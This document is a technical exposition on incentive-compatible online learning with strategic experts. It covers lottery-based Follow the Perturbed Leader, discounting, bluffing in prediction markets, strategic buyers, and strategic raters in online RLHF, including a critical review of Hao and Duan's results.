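After the outcome becomes known, the algorithm records the new losses, discards all its draws and starts again from the first step.

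For the five raters who reported 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 before an outcome of 1, the two kinds of lottery have these odds:

| Report | Squared error | Chance of a point under ELF-X | Chance of a sad point under FPL-ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 24.84% | 10.05% |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 23.24% | 10.45% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 21.84% | 10.80% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 17.84% | 11.80% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 12.24% | 13.20% |

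Under FPL-ELF, there is a 43.7% chance that nobody receives a sad point. An expert's chance of receiving one depends only on her own loss and always lies between 1/(2N) and 3/(4N). This keeps the amount of randomness in each lottery roughly constant whatever the experts report.

The honesty proof becomes simpler too. Take an expert who is aiming at some later round. Let c₀ be her chance of selection in that round if nobody receives a sad point for the present round, and c₁ her chance if she receives one herself. Her report cannot change her rivals' odds. It only shifts probability between these two cases, so her chance of selection is

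a constant − (c₀ − c₁)/(4N) × her expected loss

A sad point can never help her, so c₀ is at least as large as c₁. It is strictly larger because there is some chance that no expert receives a sad point in any of the other lotteries and that she has the lowest tie-breaker. She would then be selected without a sad point in this lottery, but not with one. Reporting her belief is therefore her only best strategy, whichever later round she has in mind.

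The argument works for events with more than two outcomes, provided the loss is strictly proper and lies between 0 and 1. Squared error summed over all outcomes can exceed 1, so a designer has to scale it down first. Komiyama and colleagues allow for a factor equal to the number of outcomes, but halving the sum is enough because it never exceeds 2.

### Fresh draws and frozen draws

The algorithm repeats every past lottery before each round. Over 10,000 rounds that comes to about 50 million lotteries, which a computer can run easily.

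Redrawing the lottery results preserves an expert's incentive to be honest. If the results were permanent, she might infer from the selections that she was ten sad points behind with five rounds to go. Honesty would still be a best strategy, but so would anything else, because no report could get her selected. With fresh draws, she always has some chance of having no sad points, and her loss in every past round still affects her odds.

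To bound the regret, Komiyama and colleagues use a second algorithm, FPL-SELF, which draws each lottery once and keeps the result. They use it only in the proof. Each past lottery has the same odds in both algorithms, so in any round the two select each expert with the same probability. Their expected regret is therefore the same, provided the losses do not depend on the algorithm's earlier selections.

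The regret proof uses honesty to meet that condition. Komiyama and colleagues assume that all outcomes and beliefs are fixed in advance. Experts report their beliefs under FPL-ELF, so the losses are also fixed in advance. The proof then runs FPL-SELF, whose own incentives no longer matter, on these losses.

### Sad points as random noise

Both algorithms are versions of Follow the Perturbed Leader, with the lotteries supplying the random noise. To see this, define an expert's estimated loss in a round as

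4N × (her sad points in that round) − 2

Her chance of a sad point is (1/N)(½ + ¼ℓ), so the estimate equals ℓ on average. Any single estimate is very inaccurate. With 100 experts, it is 398 if she receives a sad point and −2 if she does not. Since every expert's estimate uses the same formula, the expert with the lowest estimated total is the one with the fewest sad points.

The error in the estimated total loss is a random walk with one step per round. After 10,000 rounds with 100 experts, its standard deviation is roughly 3,000, while the total loss itself cannot exceed 10,000. With five experts, the standard deviation is between 600 and 710.

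The regret proof starts from a hypothetical algorithm that has access to the result of each round's lottery before making its selection. This algorithm's total estimated loss is no higher than the best expert's. FPL-SELF makes the same selections except when the leader changes, and each change adds at most 4N to its estimated loss. Its regret is therefore at most 4N times the expected number of leader changes, plus a term for the noise.

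A leader can lose her place only if a rival is within one sad point of her and the lottery picks her as the candidate, which happens with probability 1/N. This 1/N cancels the N in the harm from a lead change. The lottery has to use sad points because in a lottery for good points, a close rival can overtake the leader whenever the lottery picks somebody else, which it almost always does when there are many experts.

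The last step is to estimate how often the two lowest totals are within one point of each other. After t rounds, an expert has at least t/(2N) sad points on average, and random variation typically shifts her total by the square root of that number. The chance that the two lowest totals are this close is therefore of order √(N/t), ignoring logarithmic factors. Summing this over all T rounds gives a multiple of √(TN).

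The difficult part of the proof is making this estimate precise when the odds differ from round to round, because a sum of coin tosses with unequal odds has no convenient formula. Komiyama and colleagues move pairs of probabilities apart while keeping each pair's sum the same, which makes extreme totals less likely. Repeating this step leaves coin tosses with equal odds, plus some fixed terms, and standard results give a bound for these.

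Their theorem states that, for T of at least N, the expected regret is of order

√(TN) × ln T

The notation in the abstract omits the logarithm, which Komiyama and colleagues believe is an artefact of their proof. This was the first no-regret guarantee for an algorithm that makes forward-looking experts exactly honest. However, with the constants in the proof, the bound falls below T, the largest possible regret, only after more than ten billion rounds, even with five experts, so it is of little use for runs of practical length.

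### What exact honesty costs with many experts

With honest experts, the best possible regret is of order √(T ln N). The difference from √(TN) is modest for a handful of experts and large for a crowd. For 10,000 rounds, leaving out the constants, the expressions are:

| Experts | √(T ln N) | √(TN) | √(TN) × ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 127 | 224 | 2,059 |
| 100 | 215 | 1,000 | 9,210 |
| 1,000 | 263 | 3,162 | 29,126 |

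For 100 experts, the second expression is about 4.7 times the first. By comparison, Frongillo and colleagues prove a full bound, including constants, of 1,357 for Hedge with forward-looking experts.

A rough calculation suggests that the √(TN) bound fairly describes FPL-ELF's actual regret. Suppose one expert has an average loss of 0.1 per round and 99 others have 0.2. After 10,000 rounds, she can expect 52.5 sad points and each of the others 55, but chance typically moves each total by about 7. Her probability of selection is therefore only about 2%, compared with 1% if the algorithm ignored losses, so the regret is close to √(TN) = 1,000. With a larger T and an advantage of √(N/T) instead of 0.1, she would be equally hard to distinguish from the others, and the regret would again be close to √(TN).

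If the gap stayed at 0.1, FPL-ELF would need about 540,000 rounds before it selected her half the time. Hedge, with its step size set for a run of that length, would need about 16,000.

The lottery also weakens the incentive to report honestly. Honesty is still each expert's only best strategy, but for one of 100 equally good experts, misreporting by 0.1 in a single round lowers the chance of selection after 10,000 rounds by less than one ten-millionth.

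Both problems arise because each lottery uses only one expert's loss, although the algorithm has seen every expert's report. Giving each expert her own lottery in every round, with a ½ + ¼ℓ chance of a sad point, would remove the factor of √N if the experts were honest, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that it would also give them a reason to lie.

Their counterexample has two experts, two rounds and a selection in round 3. The first expert regards both events as coin tosses. Her rival reports 1 in round 1, and she believes he will know the answer in round 2. He is likely to do better than her in round 2, so being level with him after round 1 would not help her much. She needs a lead, and her best chance of getting one is to do well if the first outcome is 0, when he does badly. With squared error, her best report in round 1 is about 0.495 instead of 0.5.

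The lie raises her chance of selection by only about 2.5 millionths. It is a small example of the risk-taking that the Weighted-Score Update encourages in an expert who expects to fall behind. With separate lotteries, both experts can receive a sad point for the same round, so her chance of selection depends on the product of their losses. FPL-ELF avoids this product by considering only one candidate at a time. The counterexample shows that separate lotteries are not exactly truthful, but they might still be approximately truthful.

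Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that any algorithm that makes forward-looking experts exactly honest must have belief regret of at least order √(TN). They have not proved this, and the question appears to be open. If they are right, the extra regret comes from the experts' foresight, because the Weighted-Score Update makes myopic experts exactly honest with regret of order √(T ln N).

The closest proved result is Frongillo and colleagues' lower bound of order N ln N events for ELF and similar contests. It supports the conjecture, but it covers only one family of rules and measures success by the choice of a winner, not by regret.

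Frongillo and colleagues also suggest how an exactly truthful contest might avoid the dependence on N. If an expert's payoff under Hedge were a concave function of all her reports taken together, the contest would have an equilibrium. The organiser could then ask the experts for their beliefs and submit the equilibrium reports on their behalf, so that nobody would gain by lying if the others were honest. The obstacle is that their current bound on the curvature worsens with the number of events. Even if the approach worked, it would not refute the conjecture, which concerns algorithms that make honesty best whatever the other experts report.

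### When the algorithm sees only one report

Under bandit feedback, the algorithm of Komiyama and colleagues explores with probability ε in each round, selecting an expert uniformly at random and keeping her loss for future lotteries. In all other rounds it selects the expert with the fewest sad points, using only the losses from earlier exploration rounds. Experts do not know in advance which kind of round they are in, so honesty is again their only best strategy for every later round. With ε = (N/T)^(1/3), regret is of order T^(2/3) N^(1/3) ln T. For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, about 2,150 rounds go to exploration, and the regret expression without its logarithm is also about 2,150, compared with 1,000 for the best possible rate with honest experts. Mortazavi and colleagues found the same power of T for the bandit version of the Weighted-Score Update. A different update later improved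 on it for myopic experts, but it is unknown whether a similar improvement is possible for forward-looking experts. The algorithm could recover the full-information rate of √(TN) ln T if it also received the report of a second, randomly chosen expert in each round and used her as the candidate, but a designer who pays for each report would then pay twice as much per round.

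## How discounting and delay change the gain from misreporting

An expert reports honestly under FPL-ELF, the lottery algorithm of Komiyama and colleagues, whichever later rounds she cares about, so her patience doesn't affect her reports. Her patience does matter under the Weighted-Score Update, where a forward-looking expert gives up a little share in the next round to improve her prospects in later rounds. The less she cares about those later rounds, the less she gives up.

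The discount factor δ can represent an agent's impatience or, as Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, her uncertainty about whether she will take part in later rounds. If she stays for each further round with probability δ, a payoff k rounds away is worth δᵏ times its size to her on average. Her effective horizon is the sum 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 rounds when δ is 0.9 and 100 rounds when δ is 0.99.

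### The two-round example with a discount factor

In the example of Freeman and colleagues, an expert with a belief of 0.7 gains by reporting slightly less in round 1 because she cares only about her share in round 3. They do not consider discounting, but a little algebra extends the example to an expert who wants to maximise

expected share in round 2 + δ × expected share in round 3

Suppose she reports 0.7 − s in round 1. This lowers her expected share in round 2 by 0.25ηs². She carries the same loss into round 3, where it counts δ times as much, so the total cost is 0.25ηs²(1 + δ). The benefit of a less variable share appears only in round 3, and is worth 0.01134η³s × δ. The difference between benefit and cost is greatest when

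s ≈ 0.0227η² × δ/(1 + δ)

and the gain is then about 0.00013η⁵ × δ²/(1 + δ). With the largest permitted step size, 0.5, the results are:

| What she values | Best report in round 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 only (δ = 0) | 0.7000 | none |
| Both rounds, δ = 0.5 | 0.6981 | 0.7 millionths |
| Both rounds, δ = 0.9 | 0.6973 | 1.7 millionths |
| Both rounds equally (δ = 1) | 0.6972 | 2.0 millionths |
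| Round 3 only | 0.6943 | 4.0 millionths |

Even an expert who does not discount future rounds misreports by only half as much as one who cares only about round 3, because she also cares about her share in round 2.

The factor δ/(1 + δ) is her average wait for a payoff, counted in rounds after the next one and weighted by how much she values each round. Over many rounds the average wait is δ/(1 − δ), or 9 rounds at δ = 0.9. If all later rounds look like round 2, the best lie is therefore about 0.0227η² × δ/(1 − δ), as long as her effective horizon is too short for her to expect to win most of the weight within it. The lie levels off for longer horizons. With a step size of 0.1, the rough approximation used earlier for longer horizons gives a lie of 0.0002 at δ = 0.5, 0.0018 at δ = 0.9, 0.0053 at δ = 0.99 and about 0.006 with no discounting.

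Discounting matters more when the outcome of one round changes an expert's prospects in the next. In the earlier example, the leader with 80% of the weight and a belief of 0.5 should report about 0.19 if she cares only about her final share. If she values being selected in each round, her best report is about 0.37 at δ = 0.99 and 0.45 at δ = 0.9.

### Bluffing in prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market have another reason to mislead, because other traders may act on what they say. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) study a market in which an automated market maker displays a probability for an event and traders take turns changing it. A trader who moves it from p to q receives ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, so moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.69 or loses 0.41. The rule is proper, so a trader who can move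 only once should move the probability to her belief. In *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets*, Dimitrov and Sami (2008) point out that a trader who can return might first mislead the others and then profit by correcting their mistakes.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. Alice and Bob each toss one privately, then trade in a market on whether both landed heads. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. With fair coins, the market starts at 0.25. Suppose Alice has tails, so she knows the coins did not both land heads. If she is honest, she moves the probability to 0 and earns 0.29. If she bluffs, she raises it to 0.5, as she would with heads, and expects to lose 0.41 on that trade. If Bob has tails too, he moves the probability to 0, and her second trade earns nothing. If he has heads, he raises it to 0.75, and she earns 1.39 by bringing it down to 0. He has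 heads half the time, so her average total from bluffing is also 0.29.

She is therefore indifferent, and in equilibrium she bluffs one third of the time when she has tails. Bob stops at 0.75 because he allows for this bluffing. The example restricts Alice's first trade to either an honest one or the one she would make with heads, so it shows that bluffing can occur in equilibrium but not how an unrestricted trader would bluff.

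Whether bluffing pays depends on how the traders' information is related. If Alice and Bob each own a product from the same batch, and each knows only whether their own has broken, both have evidence about the quality of the materials. Their signals are independent once the quality is known. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this case, the only equilibrium in a market with any finite number of trades is for traders to reveal their information honestly at their first opportunity. Much of Alice's information loses its value once Bob has traded, so she does better to trade on it first.

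The opposite holds when the signals are independent to begin with and jointly determine the event, as votes determine an election. Each piece of information is then worth more when combined with the others, so a trader gains by waiting or misleading other traders. In the two-coin example, knowing one toss is worth 0.216 in expected profit, and knowing both is worth 0.562. If every signal always matters and at least one trader trades more than once, honesty by everyone is not an equilibrium. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades.

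Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payoffs from later trades by a factor δ that the market operator chooses. In the coin example, suppose the operator multiplies Alice's payoff from the third trade by δ. Working through the equilibrium again gives a probability of bluffing with tails of

1 / (4^(1/δ) − 1)

which is 33% without discounting, 27% at δ = 0.9 and 7% at δ = 0.5. Bluffing becomes rarer but never disappears.

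For two traders with independent signals, Chen and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the discounted market, the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. They measure the error as the relative entropy between the market's probability and the probability justified by the traders' combined information. The guaranteed rate depends on the discount factor δ and on a coefficient equal to the value of the two signals separately divided by their value together. If this coefficient never fell below 0.5 during trading, the bound on the expected error would halve about every 45 trades at δ = 0.9 and every 470 at δ = 0.99. Heavier discounting makes the guaranteed rate faster, but it also reduces the payment to a trader who learns something important late.

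It is unclear how often traders bluff in practice. Sami thinks bluffing could be quite widely profitable, according to The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*. Chen and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on price manipulation as mixed. That evidence comes from markets without an automated market maker.

This kind of bluffing does not arise in the standard model of weighted experts. Each round has a new event, so an expert cannot correct an earlier forecast, and under the usual assumptions, her rivals learn nothing from it. Bluffing could arise if experts saw one another's reports on related questions. A driver might report at 5:20 that a jammed road is clear so that a rival misjudges it at 5:40 and loses weight. The theorems on discounted markets do not give the size of such a lie.

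An algorithm that rewards experts with influence also cannot simply reduce later rewards. Suppose it reset all shares to 1/N after each round with some probability r. An expert's discount factor would fall from δ to δ(1 − r), because a report has no effect beyond the next reset, but each reset would also erase what the algorithm had learned. With five experts and a reset every 100 rounds on average, the regret bound for the Weighted-Score Update would stay at about 0.25 per round, however long the run.

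### A patient buyer hides what she would pay

Learning from a patient person is harder if nothing ever reveals whether she was honest. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round at a price between 0 and 1 and learns only whether the buyer accepts. Their motivating case is online advertising, where one advertiser is often the only bidder for a space.

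If the seller sets prices with an ordinary no-regret algorithm, the buyer can reject every price above a few cents. Higher prices then earn nothing, so the algorithm soon offers a few cents in almost every round. Its regret is small, since no fixed price would have earned more against the same pattern of rejections. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. The shortfall, called strategic regret, plays the same role as belief regret does for experts.

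One of their algorithms starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a small percentage after every rejection. If the buyer's value never changes, her best plan is to reject up to some point and accept from then on. Rejecting once more costs her one purchase but makes all later ones slightly cheaper, so she holds out longer if she is more patient. Take a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a run of 10,000 rounds, for which the recommended price cut is about 1%. Her best responses are:

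| Buyer's discount factor | Price at which she starts buying | Seller's strategic regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 750 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 4,030 |
| 0.999 | 0.07 | 7,290 |

An honest buyer would have brought in 8,000. Amin and colleagues prove that the regret of this algorithm is at most of order H√T, where H is the buyer's effective horizon. The algorithm is therefore no-regret if H grows more slowly than √T.

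A second algorithm handles values that vary from round to round. It tries every price for a while, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. Long trials improve the seller's estimates and discourage deception, because the buyer has to turn down many good offers before she benefits. If H is of order T^(1/4), this algorithm has regret of order T^(1/2), ignoring logarithms, compared with T^(3/4) for the first.

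Amin and colleagues prove that every seller's algorithm has regret of at least H/12 against some buyer. If the buyer does not discount, H equals T, so the seller's regret per round never approaches zero. The proof treats the whole run as one sale. Because a buyer can always act as if she had a different value, the seller's algorithm must satisfy the same constraints as a single auction in which she announces her value. No such auction captures the full value of every possible buyer.

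The impossibility result for pricing does not carry over to weighted experts. Frongillo and colleagues showed that Hedge has vanishing belief regret per round even if experts do not discount. Hedge scores every forecast against the outcome, whereas a seller cannot check a buyer's rejection of a price against what she would really have paid. Misreporting therefore lowers an expert's score on average, and no single report can move the weights far.

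*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the bidders learn and the auctioneer can exploit their algorithms. It looks for no-regret algorithms that limit the revenue an auctioneer can extract this way.

### Delaying the response to each report

The seller could also wait before acting on what he observes. Haghtalab and colleagues develop this idea for any situation in which a principal repeatedly chooses an action and an agent responds. In one application, a defender assigns guards to targets, and an attacker may pass up the best target so that the defender protects the wrong one later.

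Suppose the principal ignores every response for D rounds, and the agent can earn between 0 and 1 per round. Her response today can then affect only payoffs at least D rounds away. Even if it raised all of them from 0 to 1, it would be worth no more than

δ^D + δ^(D+1) + δ^(D+2) + … = δ^D/(1 − δ)

She will therefore never sacrifice more than this amount today. The delay needed to bring it down to 0.01 is:

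| Discount factor | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 |

The delay has to grow slightly faster than the agent's effective horizon. If she does not discount, no delay is long enough, because her response still affects every round after the delay and each of those rounds matters to her as much as the present one. In a run of 10,000 rounds, a delay of 66 would leave more than 9,900 rounds in which she could benefit.

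The delay slows the principal's learning. He can turn any learning algorithm into a delayed one by running D copies in rotation, but this may multiply his regret by up to D. Haghtalab and colleagues limit this increase by planning a whole batch of actions before looking at the responses. With their method, a seller facing an unknown demand curve has regret of order √T plus the buyer's effective horizon, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm also has to tolerate small errors, because an agent with little to gain from lying may still lie a little. If the principal does not know δ, he can in some applications run several versions with increasing delays and combine their results, but the horizon then multiplies the regret.

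The argument assumes that an agent who misreports loses something today. The attacker loses a good target and the buyer loses a purchase, but an expert who cares only about her share of the weight loses nothing until that share changes. If the algorithm applies each result D rounds late, the delay multiplies the rewards for honesty and lying by the same factor, δ^D, so the best lie in the two-round example stays the same.

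Updating the weights in blocks does help. Suppose the algorithm keeps the shares fixed for B rounds, then applies one Weighted-Score Update to each expert's average loss. An honest report is still best for the next block, and the block after that now counts only δ^B as much. Repeating the algebra for two blocks gives a best lie of

0.0227η² × δ^B/(1 + δ^B)

where η is the usual step size for an update every round. (An update every B rounds needs a step size √B times larger, but each report makes up only 1/B of the average, and the two changes cancel in this formula.) With blocks of 66 rounds, the lie becomes about 500 times smaller at δ = 0.9, but only about a third smaller at δ = 0.99. If the expert does not discount, it does not change at all.

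Using blocks of B rounds multiplies the regret bound by √B. For five experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 254 to about 2,060 with blocks of 66 rounds, and to about 7,680 with blocks of 917. By comparison, always forecasting 0.5 guarantees a total loss of 2,500. Since the misreport without blocks is already tiny when rounds are independent, blocks this long would rarely be worth using just to reduce it.

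A designer who can pay experts directly could also pay each one 1 minus that expert's squared error in every round. A misreport of s would then immediately cost the expert s² on average. With this payment, the argument of Haghtalab and colleagues applies unchanged, provided that a full share for one round is worth no more to the expert than one unit of pay. A delay that limits the future benefit to 0.01 limits the lie to 0.1. Limiting the lie to 0.01 takes a delay of 110 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 1,375 at δ = 0.99. These figures allow for the worst case, in which one report decides the expert's share for the rest of the run. A small step size rules that out, so shorter delays would usually be enough.

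### When patience makes honesty easier

In the cases so far, patience has made honesty harder to secure, but it can make honesty easier to secure when people care about the decisions themselves, because a planner can then reward honesty with influence over future decisions. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, study a planner who repeatedly gives a single resource, such as a conference room, to one of several people. Only they know how much they need it on a given day, and the planner cannot charge them.

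If someone allocates a room only once, everybody will claim to need it badly, so the best option is to give it to the person with the highest average need. For two people whose needs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this yields an average value of 0.5, compared with 0.67 if the room went to whoever needed it more.

In a repeated setting, the planner can track how much future benefit he has promised each person. Someone who reports a greater need is more likely to get the room today, but the planner reduces her promised benefit, which gives her less weight in later decisions. Balseiro and colleagues set these reductions so that honesty is an equilibrium in every period. As δ approaches 1, the outcome approaches the one the planner would choose if he knew everyone's needs. For two people, the remaining inefficiency shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, so moving from 0.99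 to 0.999 reduces it about tenfold, and no mechanism can make it shrink faster. With the older method of giving people a fixed budget of high reports, the same change would reduce it by a factor of about three at best.

Patience helps because a patient person values future access enough to accept it as payment. Somebody with δ = 0 would not.

Carrasco and Fuchs, in *From Equals to Despots*, find the same trade-off when a group makes a joint decision, such as the members of a monetary union setting policy. The ideal policy is an average of what the members want, so a member who wants a fairly high interest rate has a reason to ask for a very high one. If nobody cares about the future, the only remedy is to make the decision less sensitive to what members say. If they do care, the group can give an extreme request more weight today and reduce that member's influence later. This comes close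 to the ideal as δ approaches 1, but Carrasco and Fuchs prove that the best such scheme eventually turns one member into a dictator, because influence keeps moving between members as they trade later influence for more weight today, until one of them has none left.

The promise of future allocations works less well when people's needs change slowly. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, analyse a designer who deals with one person whose need switches randomly between two levels. They find that efficiency falls over time and that persistent needs make the problem harder.

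An expert who wants a higher forecast can make this kind of trade, but one who only wants weight cannot, because she does not care what the algorithm forecasts today. The Weighted-Score Update penalizes exaggeration, but only slightly. In the earlier case of five equal raters and a step size of 0.127, a rater who overstates her belief by 0.1 lowers her expected share by about 0.0002 and raises the average forecast by 0.02 in that round. If she would have used the lost share to exaggerate by the same amount in later rounds, she loses about 0.00002 of influence over the forecast per round. For that loss to match the gain, she would need an effective horizon of about 1,000 rounds, or a δ of 0.999.

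## Raters who seek long-run influence in online preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. In online RLHF, the developer collects new judgments after each round of training and then trains the model again. Hao and Duan modelled strategic raters in this process in 2024 and extended the model in May 2026. As with the five raters, in each cycle the raters state probabilities, the developer trains the model on the weighted average, and later outcomes reset the weights through the multiplicative weights update. A rater's loss for the cycle is her average squared error over all the prompts. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes preferred answers more likely while keeping the model close to a fixed reference version.

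Hao and Duan give a weekly cycle as an example. At that pace, the 100 rounds of their first simulation would take almost two years.

### The game and the honesty proof

Hao and Duan describe the process as a dynamic Bayesian game, in which players with private information act repeatedly. Each rater privately knows her own probabilities, also knows the weighting rule, and chooses her reports to maximise the expected sum of her raw weights over all T rounds. The developer wants low belief regret.

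The honesty proof starts from the familiar fact that, with squared error and a linear update, honest reporting is best for a rater's raw weight in the next round. This remains true when averaging over prompts, even if their outcomes are correlated. Hao and Duan then say that any misreport also lowers a rater's weight in every later round. This follows from the earlier product argument if the rounds are independent, a condition Hao and Duan do not state in the proof.

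The condition is doubtful in RLHF because the raters' reports help to train the model that writes the next pairs. Suppose that a rater judges terse summaries well. If she overstates her belief in their favor by 0.1 in one cycle, the model writes more of them, and her expected squared error falls by 0.0002 in each of the next 50 cycles, or 0.01 in total. But the overstatement also adds 0.1² = 0.01 to her expected squared error in the current cycle, so she breaks even. Overstating by 0.05 instead would add a quarter as much error and bring half the benefit, which is the best she can do. These figures are invented, but the proof does not rule out such a case.

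A smaller problem is that a rater has no incentive either to lie or to be honest in the last round, T. Her payoff counts her weight only up to that round, and her report in round T can only affect her weight afterward.

With honest raters and a step size of (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), Hao and Duan prove that

regret ≤ 3√(T ln N / 2)

This bound is about 6% higher than the one for the Weighted-Score Update, and just as uninformative for short runs. With five raters, it would take about 2,900 rounds, or 56 years of weekly cycles, for the bound to fall to 0.05 per round. Actual regret can be much lower than the bound.

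### The rival methods and the experiments

The 2024 paper compares the rule with a plain average and with the median of the reports. Neither method adjusts to how accurate each rater is, so both have regret linear in T in the worst case. Hao and Duan also call the median untruthful. In their model, a rater has weight only if her report is the median, so all raters do best by giving the same report, whatever it is. The 2026 analysis proves only that the median has linear regret, even when raters are honest, but its conclusion lists the median among untruthful methods.

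The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what raters want. A rater who wants to be the median should copy the others. But if she wants the final label to be as close as possible to her own view, she has no reason to lie when the label is the median report. Moving her report further from the median on the same side changes nothing, and crossing to the other side can only push the label away from her view.

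In 2026, Hao and Duan added a method that infers the right answers from the raters' reports and rewards raters for agreeing with those answers. Suppose the method starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 70% of the time, and four of them choose the first answer. With a uniform prior, the formula gives the fifth rater an estimated accuracy of 66% if she agrees with the others and 36% if she dissents, regardless of what she believes the answer is.

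Hao and Duan also compare against Hedge, which gives raters only a slight incentive to lie. With five raters, 20 rounds and the step size above, a rater who believes 0.7 and wants raw weight should report about 0.72. The lies shrink with the step size, so Hedge's regret per round should still vanish when raters respond optimally. In the 2026 simulation with 50 raters, however, its regret per round does not fall as the run gets longer. The simulated raters probably lied more than was in their interest, but Hao and Duan do not explain how they generated the misreports.

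The illustration with five simulated raters is an easy test because the best rater's reports are within 0.1 of the outcome, while the others miss by 0.45 to 0.85. After 500 rounds, the best rater has more than 90% of the weight. The setup guarantees that the median would do badly, because it is always the third-best rater's report, which leans towards the wrong answer every time.

The 2026 experiment with a real language model uses radio data. The "raters" are receivers that estimate whether each of four WiFi channels is busy, and the researchers train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer "busy" or "idle". Each of the 20 rounds has 20,000 training items and 5,000 test items. The new rule achieves the highest "win-rate", and the median comes second.

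The win-rate is the fraction of test items that the retrained model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. It does not subtract items on which retraining replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so a model that always gave the opposite answer to GPT-2 would achieve the highest possible win-rate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overall accuracy. It also provides no evidence about how human raters respond to the rule, because no people took part.

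### Raw weight as pay, share as influence

Raters in the 2026 model seek "long-term influence or payment". If the developer pays each rater in proportion to her raw weight, the model uses the right payoff, and honesty is best when rounds are independent. But raw weights can only fall, so with five raters and 100 rounds, a rater with an average squared error of 0.2 would end up with about 9% of her starting pay, even if she was the best of the five.

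The developer trains the model on shares, so raters who want influence over the model value their shares. Freeman and colleagues showed, in an example with three experts, that experts who value shares can gain by misreporting under this same update. The honesty theorem therefore does not cover these raters.

Hao and Duan come close to acknowledging this in a footnote. They say their result also holds if the payoff is any increasing function of the expected sum of weights. This adds little, since whatever maximises a number also maximises an increasing function of it. They call it "inherently difficult" to extend the result to payoffs that depend on the path or distribution of the weights. A share is such a payoff, because its expected value depends on how a rater's weight and her rivals' weights vary together.

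Over a single cycle, many prompts make the problem smaller. In the three-expert example, the first expert believes 0.5, but her best report is about 0.533. If she judged 50 independent prompts of this kind per cycle, each outcome would move the weights only a fiftieth as much, and her best report would be about 0.501. If all 50 prompts depended on the same question of taste, so that their outcomes always agreed, her best report would still be about 0.533.

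Over many cycles, Hedge has a stronger guarantee for raters who want influence. A cycle with 50 prompts is equivalent to 50 rounds with a step size of η/50. The theorem of Frongillo and colleagues then applies if the outcomes are independent and the raters' beliefs are fixed in advance. With η = 0.12, any report more than about 0.01 from a rater's belief is strictly dominated, however far ahead she looks. No comparable theorem exists for the linear rule, but it plausibly behaves similarly because the two updates are nearly the same when the step size is small.

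### Asking one rater per round

Collecting every rater's opinion is expensive, so the 2026 paper also has a version in which the developer consults one rater per round. It selects her with a probability equal to her share and updates only her weight. Her raw weight has two parts:

w = (1 − β)g + β

Here g is a rater's score, which starts at 1 and falls as she incurs losses, and β is a small constant that keeps every rater's weight above zero. To account for infrequent selection, the rule divides a selected rater's loss by her chance of selection and then reduces the result slightly.

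Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximises a selected rater's expected weight in the next round. For later rounds, they repeat the first proof's claim that any deviation from honesty lowers all subsequent weights. But the product argument no longer quite works, because the size of the reduction depends on her chance of selection, which depends on her earlier reports. A short calculation shows that a rater who cares about her weights in the next two rounds should lie slightly. With five raters and parameters set for 2,500 rounds, her best report differs from the honest one by only about a billionth.

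A rater who wants a larger share of the total weight already has a larger reason to misreport in the next round. Her rivals' weights stay fixed when she is selected, so each extra unit of her own weight adds less to her share than the one before. She therefore benefits from less variable losses and should move her report towards 0.5. In the same case, a rater who believes the probability is 0.7 should report about 0.6993.

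The regret theorem has a more serious problem. Hao and Duan state a bound of 2√7 × √(NT ln N), but the end of the proof replaces 1/N with the supposedly larger 2β/N. This step is valid only if β is at least one half, but the theorem requires β to be at most one half.

The error matters because the constant β can eventually become much larger than the scores. Suppose there are five raters and a million rounds, and the best rater has a loss of 0.2 in every round while the others have 0.3. The recommended β is about 0.002, and the best rater's score falls below it after about 143,000 rounds. Soon after that, all five raters have almost equal weights, and the developer selects among them nearly at random. By a rough calculation, the regret is about 77,000, while the stated bound is 15,000.

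The published simulation does not show this because its best rater is almost perfect. Her score hardly falls in 2,500 rounds, and her chance of selection rises to nearly 80%. For raters who value being selected in later rounds, Komiyama and colleagues prove a guarantee when the algorithm sees one report per round, but their regret bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

### Where the right answers come from

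Everything described so far requires the developer to find out later which answer was right. For traffic in California, nearly 40,000 road detectors make this possible. For radio channels, Hao and Duan propose decoding the acknowledgements that receivers sent at the time. For the Reddit summaries, the right answer is the one customers prefer.

Hao and Duan allow for some errors in the check. If it gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a rater with belief b should report

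(1 − 2ε)b + ε

which is the probability that the check will favour the first answer. With ε = 0.1, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.82. Errors of this size also add 0.2 per round to the regret bound, which is almost the entire loss from always forecasting 0.5.

The assumption that errors are random may not hold. If customers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a rater who wants weight should predict that preference. A careful rater who marks down a popular but misleading summary then loses weight relative to one who predicts what customers will like. The developer may want raters to predict customers' preferences on questions of taste, but perhaps not on questions of accuracy or harm.

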